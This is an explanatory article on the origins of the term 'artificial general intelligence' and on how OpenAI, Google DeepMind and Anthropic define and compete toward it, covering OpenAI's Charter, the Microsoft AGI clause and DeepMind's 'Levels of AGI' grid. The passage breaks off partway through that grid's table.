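# The race to artificial general intelligence: how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe their goal, and what the story of a race does

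## Where the term AGI came from and how three companies took it up

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the mental work people can do. Three companies have declared it, or something close to it under another name, as their goal: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which makes Gemini; and Anthropic, which makes Claude. People in the industry call them frontier labs because they train the most capable AI models of their time. The three define AGI differently and have changed how they talk about it. Journalists, politicians and the companies' own executives still often describe them as racing each other, or China, to build it.

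### Generality and level

How close a machine has come to AGI depends on both its generality, meaning how many kinds of task it can handle, and its level, meaning how well it handles each of them. Musser illustrates the difference with two examples in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article for Scientific American. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for anything else, so it has a very high level and almost no generality. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but had a low level. They were barely articulate, but a user could ask them for a translation, a summary or a recipe and get some kind of answer.

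On these two scales, AGI means wide generality at roughly the human level or above. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work, is equally general but at a much higher level. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) quotes a 1965 definition by the statistician I. J. Good that combines the two scales. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", where "all" describes its generality and "far surpass" its level.

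In practice, people conflate AGI with superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now use the term AGI mean what he would call superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the US Marine Corps University, treats the two terms as synonyms. As a result, two people can agree about what existing machines can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Someone who cares only about generality can hold that it arrived several years ago, as Agüera y Arcas does, while someone who means superintelligence can hold that it is still some way off.

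The generality scale also has problems. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term, concedes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that no real system will ever be totally general, and says only that some systems are more general than others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, where she denies that general intelligence exists at all, in machines or in people, because mental abilities can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, and partly for that reason plan badly. If she is right, a machine could stay ahead of people on some abilities and behind on others indefinitely, with no single point at which it matches them. A language model would still be far more general than a calculator, but it would be hard to say when a machine had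 reached the human level, where the companies want to draw their line.

### A word for an old ambition

The ambition to build AGI is about half a century older than the popular use of the term. In the summer of 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for funds so that ten men could spend two months of 1956 at Dartmouth College studying what they called artificial intelligence. Their proposal, which Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* reproduces, was based on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. By 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were predicting that, in "a visible future", machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

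The problem turned out to be much harder than they thought, and researchers made progress by building programs for one task at a time. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) describes the result as a shift from machines that have intelligence to machines that depend on the ingenuity of their programmers. The standard example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess.

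In that same year Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, made the first known use in print of the phrase "artificial general intelligence", in a paper about war. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) is mostly about molecular manufacturing, the hypothetical building of goods and weapons atom by atom with machines that copy themselves. AI appears as a second technology with similar consequences. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. They would not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in such jobs. Gubrud expected rival states to feel pressure to start building up first, and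 feared "a new arms race".

Few people noticed Gubrud's paper, and Goertzel learned of it only later. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on attempts to build AI with broad, human-level abilities. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative, since narrow AI is real too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In an interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel recalled thinking that the term "lacked a certain pizazz" but that nobody had offered a better one. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* names Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss as joint coiners. The book itself, *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), presents the term as a name for a previously unnamed body of work, distinguished by its focus on "engineering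 general intelligence in the short term".

Other sources give different dates. Merriam-Webster dates the first known use to 1989, eight years before Gubrud. Dictionary.com's entry for *artificial general intelligence* gives 2005–10, which fits the book but not Gubrud's earlier use. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* puts the coinage in the mid-20th century, probably confusing the term with the ambition. The 1989 date is harder to dismiss, because someone could easily have hit upon the phrase by accident and an earlier passing use may well exist. But Merriam-Webster prints its years of first use without the quotations behind them, and Goertzel, who publicly asked readers for anything earlier than 1997, mentions no such find. The discrepancy remains unresolved, and Gubrud's is the earliest use with a text that anyone can check.

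Goertzel told Muehlhauser that a main purpose of the term was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators to his own projects, though he also wanted to encourage work on AGI more broadly. In 2006, he and Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality, held a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. There he realised how many AI researchers were hiding an interest in general intelligence to protect their reputations. A full conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008, and then one every year. The organisers took no position on how to build AGI, so the community had no common method for reaching its shared goal.

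Other researchers disagree about whether the name helped the field. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described it to Scientific American as an attempt to get back to AI's original aim. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, called it "a pejorative", because it split the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time on small problems. The two descriptions are compatible. Some of those small problems, such as teaching computers to play games, later contributed to progress in machine intelligence, which supports Bryson's objection.

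### From a conference term to three companies

Legg took the term into business in 2010, when he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. That August Hassabis, then 34, spoke at a conference hall on San Francisco Bay about ways of building AGI and faltered just before saying the word, according to a profile carried by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers. His hesitation fits what Goertzel had found in Bethesda, that this was still embarrassing to say aloud. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, giving the project the backing of one of the world's richest companies.

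OpenAI began partly as a response to that purchase. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), emailed Elon Musk. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the email, which is a court exhibit from Musk's later lawsuit. Altman thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world and start-up-style pay for the staff. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. The two announced OpenAI that December, and its charter later defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

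In February 2016 Musk wrote to colleagues that the chance of Google's DeepMind succeeding was rising every year, and that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". He wanted the company to have a "high sense of urgency". OpenAI (2024) published this email and others in answer to Musk's lawsuit. In another message from 2016, which Tom's Hardware reports, Musk described DeepMind as a cause of "extreme mental stress" and expected very bad news "if they win". In July 2017 he forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, another founder, replied with a plan for OpenAI to go from a nonprofit to a for-profit company with its own hardware, and then, at some unknown date, to a government project.

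Two months later, when Musk was demanding control of the planned for-profit, his co-founders Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, used the argument against him. They wrote to him that they shared his fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", and that it would therefore be a mistake to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Tom's Hardware attributes the dictatorship phrase to Musk, but in the email it is Sutskever and Brockman's description of his worry. Musk left the board in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

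These emails are better evidence of motive than anything the same people have said since, because they were private and predate the lawsuit, although OpenAI chose which ones to publish. Musk's testimony of April 2026 deserves more caution. Fortune (2026) reports that he traced OpenAI's origin to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had supposedly called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly prefers his own species. The clash may have happened as he told it, but the account also helped his case as a plaintiff accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission.

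Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020 and started the company in 2021. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, an early large language model. According to The Decoder, he says he left because he no longer trusted the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, not because of a technical disagreement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, adds that Amodei thought OpenAI was paying too little attention to safety. A less flattering Wall Street Journal story, carried by To Vima, accepts the safety concerns but also describes a struggle over power and credit. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. Safety did affect the company's early decisions if Singh is right, in *Anthropic*, a profile in Open magazine, that the seven founders kept their chatbot Claude from the public because they feared starting a race.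 OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and holding Claude back did not prevent a race.

Altman's first email contained the reasoning that later newcomers would use: AGI is coming whatever anyone does, it matters a great deal who builds it, and the people in the lead are the wrong ones. OpenAI's founders applied this reasoning to Google, and Anthropic's applied a version of it to OpenAI. DeepMind's founders had no comparable company to apply it to. Anyone who distrusts a company founded on this argument can use the same argument to found another.

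Musk has come to a similar view of his own part. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he said he had backed OpenAI to counter Google's near-total control of AI, and that the founding of OpenAI and the later split that produced Anthropic had sped up the race. He is hardly neutral, since he runs a competitor and two months earlier a judge had dismissed his suit after a jury found that he had brought it too late. No one can test how the decade would have gone with Google alone in front, either. But he was admitting something that counts against his own record, and the sequence of events fits what he said.

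### What the race frame assumes

A frame is a way of describing something that emphasizes some of its features over others, and so suggests what the problem is and what to do about it. Names can work this way. Mitchell points out that some of the scientists at Dartmouth in 1956 wanted to call their subject "complex information processing", and she thinks the terms people use influence how they think about the systems. If that name had been adopted, "advanced complex information processing" might frighten and excite fewer people today than AGI does. Even when a frame is accurate, people who accept it usually accept its assumptions without examining them.

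Scholars were describing AI development as a race by 2018. The subtitle of *Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018) includes "the race for artificial general intelligence", and the title alludes to the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The description has since become common in journalism. Science News, for example, describes developers as "racing toward this elusive endpoint" in an article about how nobody can define AGI.

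Calling something a race in this sense assumes four things. First, there is a finish line, a recognisable point at which someone has reached AGI. Second, there are rivals trying to reach it rather than pursuing other goals. Third, whoever reaches it first wins a lasting prize, so arriving second is much worse. Fourth, anyone who slows down loses, because the others will keep going.

All four are present in OpenAI's early emails. Altman's wish for someone to "do it first" implies a finish line and a reason to care about the order of arrival. Musk's "if they win" implies a rival and a prize, and his call for urgency implies a penalty for slowness. None of the four follows from competition alone. Carmakers compete hard, but none expects to finish, and one that delays a model by six months loses some sales and carries on. Business Today (2026) quotes Amodei's remark about OpenAI in June 2026,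 "We'll see who wins in the market". He is describing this everyday kind of competition, which could exist between companies that weren't pursuing AGI.

The assumptions can also hold separately, as Gubrud saw in 1997. He wrote of molecular manufacturing that "there isn't any race and no one is even close", and predicted that a race would probably begin once the goal seemed to be within about five years' effort. He doubted that any country would ever gain a decisive lead, since the others would be hurrying to catch up, but he still expected an arms race because each state would fear that a rival might get such a lead. On his reasoning, a race can happen without a lasting prize, as long as the competitors cannot rule one out.

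## OpenAI: from a charter definition to a "spiritual" one

OpenAI published a short Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left its board. The Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, defined the company's goal, AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's contract with Microsoft later used almost the same wording, and a great deal of money depended on it.

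### What the Charter's words leave unmeasured

In the charter's definition, "most economically valuable work" sets the generality and "outperform humans" sets the level. Like Gubrud's 1997 definition, it is about jobs, not consciousness. None of its phrases specifies a number, so it is harder to apply than it looks, even though governments already collect figures on jobs and wages.

OpenAI never said how long a system must work alone to count as "highly autonomous". A program that works alone for an hour is more autonomous than one that answers a single question, but less autonomous than one that runs unattended for a month. Autonomy also depends on what people permit. If a hospital requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis, a machine that could work alone wouldn't be allowed to, and it's unclear whether it would count as highly autonomous.

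The phrase "outperform humans" leaves unclear which humans a system has to beat. A system could do better than the average accountant but worse than the best one. It could also do slightly worse work at a thousandth of the price, which many employers would prefer. Accountants now use AI themselves, so the comparison might be with a person working alone or with a person using AI, who would be much harder to beat. Read strictly, "outperform" also sets a higher bar than "human-level AI" usually does, because a machine that exactly matched people at everything would not meet it.

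"Most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs, tasks, hours or wages, and the choice can change whether a machine counts as AGI. Suppose a town has 60 care workers earning $30,000 a year and 20 programmers earning $150,000. A machine that outperforms the programmers but can do nothing else has overtaken a quarter of the workers, who earn $3 million of the town's $4.8 million in wages, or 62.5 percent. It meets the definition if work is measured by wages, though hardly anyone would call it general, but falls far short if work is measured by the number of workers. The definition also leaves unclear whether physical work counts. If it includes tasks such as lifting patients, AGI needs a capable robot.

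Which work is economically valuable also changes over time. When a machine does a job cheaply, the pay for that job tends to fall and people move into other work, so machines could take over jobs for decades without ever doing most of the work that is valuable at any given time. OpenAI could have solved this by fixing the list of jobs as it stood in 2018, but it didn't.

Reporters simplified the definition at once. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted it, then explained that OpenAI "wants to make machines smarter than people". This version is easier to understand but even harder to measure. Five years later, OpenAI was using nearly the same words.

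### The promise to stop competing

In the Charter, OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Few companies would make this promise, but OpenAI was worried that the late stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

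With this promise OpenAI gave up the race frame's assumption that whoever slows down loses, but only for one kind of rival. It kept the rest of the frame, and on the same page committed itself to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because it thought policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. To honour both commitments, it would have to go as fast as it could until a trustworthy rival was about to win.

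The promise is weak because OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is aligned with human values and estimates the rival's chance of building AGI, which it has no way to measure. The promise also applies only if the other project gets close "before we do", so a company that believes it is ahead, or level, never has to act. In February 2026 Altman said that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026). Anyone who believed him might have concluded that several labs had a better-than-even chance within two years, including Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded one. OpenAI has not publicly offered to assist any of them.

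Whether OpenAI's promise to step aside for a rival still stands depends on which document governs the company. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), dated April 26, 2026, lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them includes that promise. The closest statement is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, which doesn't require anyone to stop competing. The document also doesn't define AGI, and it uses the term twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter.

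Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. This slightly overstates the evidence, because Altman did not withdraw the Charter or even mention it. However, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that June that "five core principles" guide its work, and linked to Altman's. The promise to step aside is therefore still published, but OpenAI no longer uses it to describe itself. Altman had committed to being transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", yet he gave no reason in his text for leaving the promise out.

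The company's tone about competition has also changed. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that, commercially, "competition drives progress". They also proposed limits on superintelligence in the post, so they were still worried about where competition might lead.

### Later wordings and their occasions

OpenAI had become a very different company by the time it reworded its definition of AGI. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, dates Microsoft's $10 billion investment to late January 2023 and the first paid ChatGPT subscriptions to February 1. That month, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The same phrase appears on OpenAI's web page *Our vision for the future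 of AGI*.

The new wording no longer mentioned work or autonomy. "Generally" could mean "in every area" or "for the most part", and a system can be smarter than people in some sense without being able to hold a job. The new wording was better suited to a public that had just encountered a chatbot. But the Charter remained published unchanged, so OpenAI now had two definitions.

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale of progress with five levels:

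1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
3. Agents, which can spend several days acting on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators, which can come up with new inventions.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization.

Executives placed the company on the first level and close to the second. Two months earlier, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, had resigned, and the company had broken up their team. The scale let staff and investors see progress between models. It also replaced a single threshold with five levels, none of which is called AGI. Readers could reasonably have taken the third, the fourth or the fifth as the point at which OpenAI would have reached its goal.

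Altman sounded much surer in January 2025. He wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to turn to superintelligence. In the previous three weeks, the company had shown o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors on reasoning tests, and had announced, on December 27, that it would end the structure that capped its investors' profits. Altman was therefore making this claim while asking investors and regulators to accept a new kind of company. Later that month he posted that OpenAI had not built AGI and told people to lower their expectations.

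Until then, the term "AGI" had helped Altman recruit, and he hadn't needed a precise definition for that. In an interview from the same month, Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (2025), he recalled that OpenAI's first recruiting pitch was "just come build AGI". He said the pitch was so "heretical" at the time that it put off 99 percent of people and left the original thinkers.

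OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after more than two years of anticipation, and many users were disappointed. Altman told reporters that the model was generally intelligent but still lacked something important, the ability to keep learning after its release. The Charter does not include this condition. Days later he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". He said that people used it in different ways, and that defining it by how much of the world's work AI can do is a problem because work keeps changing. This is a fair criticism of his own company's Charter. OpenAI was then renegotiating its contract with Microsoft, in which the term still mattered a great deal. The two companies signed a memorandum on September 11, according to GeekWire.

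That December Altman called a "code red" inside OpenAI to improve ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 had received strong reviews. On a podcast a couple of weeks later he said that AGI had gone "whooshing by" with less effect on the world than people had expected, and suggested defining superintelligence instead. He proposed that a system would qualify if it could do a better job of being president, running a major company or leading a very large laboratory than any person could, even one helped by AI. This test is more exact than anything in the Charter because it specifies the jobs and allows the human competitor to use AI. Within a year, Altman had gone from saying that OpenAI knew how to build AGI to saying that AGI had already come.

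Altman then said in a Forbes profile that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Expects to Get What He Wants* reports. A few days later he said he had meant this "as a spiritual statement, not a literal one". Getting to AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though he did not think it needed a big one, according to Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Forbes that he did not think they were anywhere close to AGI, and added, "It's not about Sam or me declaring it."

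The profile came out in early February 2026, during a bad week for OpenAI. Reuters had reported that the company was unhappy with Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's chief executive was publicly wavering over how much to invest in OpenAI. Gizmodo also mentions warnings that OpenAI could run out of cash by 2027, and says employees told Forbes that the company was trying to do too much at once. Announcing that AGI had arrived might have helped with some of these problems, but Altman took the claim back within days, and by the end of the month he was calling AGI "pretty close" again.

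### The AGI clause

Whatever Altman meant, he had a practical reason to avoid a literal claim. Under the contract in force that February, a formal declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI would have triggered a review that could have ended payments to Microsoft. These terms, usually called the AGI clause, went back to 2019.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the two companies described the clause over the years. In July 2019 OpenAI said that it needed a lot of money for computing power, and that building a product was the obvious way to raise it but would change the company's focus. Instead, it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft invested $1 billion. The licence excluded anything that counted as AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide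 when the company had reached it.

The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page document defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter's definition, except that "systems" has become "a system". The difference could have mattered in court, because a set of specialised programs, such as one for law and another for medicine, might together meet the Charter's definition even if no single program met the contract's.

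An early declaration would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology for itself, while a late one would have favoured Microsoft. The decision belonged to OpenAI's own board, so Microsoft was accepting a contract that the other side could partly cancel. The emails that GeekWire describes suggest why. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had become "very, very worried" about how far Google was ahead in training models. Amy Hood, the finance chief, noted that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from Azure, the Microsoft cloud service on which OpenAI would run. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI", so the clause must have seemed a small concession.

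OpenAI warned other investors in similar terms. In a term sheet from August 2018, described in Techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), it advised them to think of their money as a donation, since it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified that he recalled an understanding that the for-profit arm would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out". As the plaintiff, he had an interest in remembering it that way. If he remembered correctly, declaring AGI early would have cost every investor, not only Microsoft.

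By 2023 too much money was at stake to rely on a definition of AGI that nobody could apply. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Documents OpenAI had given to investors put that total at about $100 billion. Willison quotes the report, and neither company had published the agreement.

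This definition at least gave a number, but it makes little sense as a measure of intelligence, since a dull but hugely profitable advertising system could meet it and a machine that cured diseases for free could fail. It does make good financial sense. OpenAI still stood to gain from declaring AGI early, but it could no longer do so until its technology was capable of paying its early backers in full. Microsoft therefore had most of the protection that a late declaration would have given it. California Insider, reporting on a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board about the deal, puts the company's return at $92 billion. Hood had written in 2019 that the cap on profits was larger than 90 percent of public companies and hardly constraining. Once the two companies had tied AGI to that high cap, the definition became correspondingly hard to meet.

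When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, investors received ordinary stakes with no profit cap, so the profit test no longer had a maximum to refer to. Under the agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced on October 28, OpenAI would instead declare AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The companies did not name the panel's members or publish a test for AGI. They also reduced the consequences of declaring AGI, and OpenAI (2026) announced six months later that it had reduced them much further.

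| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | No date announced |
| OpenAI's share of revenue paid to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" |

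Under the October terms, OpenAI still wanted AGI early and Microsoft still wanted it late, but less strongly than before. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and Microsoft now owned about 27 percent of OpenAI. If a declaration of AGI had ended the payments, OpenAI would have kept an extra $20 of every $100 in revenue, and Microsoft would have indirectly owned about $5.40 of that. Microsoft's net loss would have been roughly $14.60, leaving aside taxes and the market's view of the shares. Microsoft could also now keep using models built after AGI, which the 2019 licence had not allowed, and could pursue AGI itself.

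This contract was in force when Altman gave his interview to Forbes, and it makes Nadella's reply look less like a philosophical remark. A declaration of AGI by Altman alone no longer had any effect, and Microsoft would have lost money if the panel had upheld one. On February 27, 2026, the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, which they did not give, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Their financial incentives therefore remained the same as in October.

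By April OpenAI wanted to sell through other companies' clouds, and this was a more urgent problem for it than AGI. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in it, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the deal (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). In the amended agreement of April 27, Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by declaring AGI, and in return the total was capped. Willison and Directions on Microsoft both take this as the end of the AGI clause. They are right about the licence and the payments, because neither side now gains anything there from declaring AGI early or late, but OpenAI didn't explicitly announce the clause's end, and the question of research methods is still open.

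Altman's statement of principles, which doesn't define AGI, came out a day before the new terms. Those terms no longer tie OpenAI's most important payments to AGI. On the day they were published, a jury trial began in Musk's lawsuit over whether OpenAI had betrayed a mission that depends on AGI.

### Honest retreat or convenient one

OpenAI's own explanation is that it expected AGI to arrive as a clear event, but the change has been gradual. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman said the founders first imagined a "point in time that everyone agrees that is the AGI", but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He said people have their own definitions, and the idea has become "almost this blurry thing".

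His example of memory supports him. The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning, much as Altman had said of GPT-5 the year before. Brockman replied that it matters whether a system can learn from a person and adapt to their needs, but that how it does so is a detail. Two years earlier, he said, people at OpenAI would have thought that a model needed to hold enormous amounts of text in view at once, but letting it write notes to itself had turned out to go "unreasonably far". If progress works this way, a series of partial fixes gradually supplies the ability that seemed to be the last one missing, and it doesn't arrive on any particular day.

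Altman's statements also fit badly with the idea that he was simply changing the meaning of AGI to suit the contract. Until April 2026 OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, so a purely calculating chief executive would have kept insisting that it was here. Altman instead called the term useless in August 2025 and retracted his boast in February. Calculation could still explain this restraint, because Microsoft had a veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, and in August 2025 OpenAI needed its consent to reorganise. A fight over AGI that summer could have done OpenAI more harm than good. But this doesn't explain why he kept making the claims.

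The case for the less flattering reading rests more on documents than on interviews. The clearest evidence is the reported $100 billion test, because no discovery about the nature of intelligence could have led anyone to it. The changes to the mission statement also support this reading. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the disappearance of the word "safely" with the company's restructuring as a for-profit. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that in 2024 OpenAI cut the statement to a single sentence, which says its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The meaning of the mission now depends almost entirely on what AGI is. Altman repeated the sentence in his 2026 principles without defining AGI, which makes it very hard to show that the company has failed.

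The two readings are mostly about different things, and each seems right about its own subject. In the contracts, two companies negotiated changes to the definition to settle who got paid. In the interviews, the speakers seem more like people who had built their careers on a word and found that it no longer referred to anything specific. Brockman's account omits that the Charter's definition already had these gaps in 2018. Gradual progress exposed them, but OpenAI had already used the definition to attract staff, reassure the public and make a promise about when it would stop.

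Altman and his colleagues can now use the term "AGI" more freely. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Brockman, declared at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra that the "AGI era" had arrived (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*). A year earlier, that remark would have raised questions about the Microsoft contract. He may have made it because the models had improved so much or because it no longer raised those questions, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell which.

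## Google DeepMind: the human mind as the yardstick

Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, still treats AGI as a literal goal, and he defines it much more strictly than OpenAI has. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) asked him at Davos that January whether he agreed with Altman that AGI had already been reached. "Absolutely not," Hassabis replied, adding that nobody should turn AGI into "a marketing term for commercial gain". He requires an AGI to show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all".

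### Everything a mind can do

Hassabis uses "all" to mean the best work people have ever done. An AGI would have to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, and a new genre of art, as Picasso or Mozart did. Solving a hard scientific problem, as DeepMind's AlphaFold did by predicting the shapes of proteins, isn't enough. He also requires physical intelligence, the control over a body that elite athletes have, so his AGI needs a very good robot.

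Hassabis uses the human mind as his yardstick because the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. A machine that matches only some of the mind's abilities may lack whatever makes the mind general. This is a good reason to start from the brain, but it doesn't show that a general machine needs every ability the brain has. Birds proved that flight was possible, but aeroplanes can fly without being able to land on a branch. Gopnik denies that people have general intelligence, so she would reject the premise that the brain proves it possible.

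A system could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI and fail Hassabis's. Suppose it works unsupervised and does bookkeeping, programming, contract drafting and most other paid work better than people, but never has an original idea. It would meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter and transform the economy, but it would fail Hassabis's test because it could not produce a new theory of physics. Very few jobs require that ability (Einstein was a patent examiner when he published the 1905 papers that made his name), so a test based on jobs barely measures it.

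In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Hassabis turned this idea into what Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* calls the "Einstein Test". *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article by 程 (2026) for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, explains how it would work. Testers would give an AI only scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it could work out Einstein's results of 1905, including special relativity, without hints. Almost no physicist alive in 1905 managed this. The test would also be hard to run, because far less text survives from before 1901 than developers use to train a modern model, so a machine might fail only because it had too little to learn from.

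No single person meets Hassabis's bar for AGI, since nobody has been Einstein, Mozart and an Olympic athlete at once. Kantrowitz suggested that a machine with all these abilities would count as superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because different people have had each of them. He reserves "superintelligence" for what no human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. His distinction is consistent, but it means his AGI would be far more capable than any person who has ever lived.

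### The 2023 grid

Hassabis's definition sets a single, high threshold for AGI. In November 2023 eight Google DeepMind researchers, including his co-founder Shane Legg, proposed a scale with several levels, most of them lower. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), they reviewed nine earlier definitions and found something missing in each. They liked that OpenAI's definition concerns what a machine can do, not how it does it. But they objected that some parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value, and that a machine produces economic value only once somebody puts it to work.

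"Levels of AGI" rates a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone uses it or allows it to work alone. The paper rates autonomy separately, on its own six levels, because people may choose to keep a very capable system under close control. Under its scheme, an AGI must be able to learn new skills but doesn't need to perform physical tasks, though doing so adds to its generality.

Their grid has two columns, for narrow and general systems, and six rows for levels of performance. A system's percentile is the share of people it matches or outperforms.

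| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, a service in which people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or slightly better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
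| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
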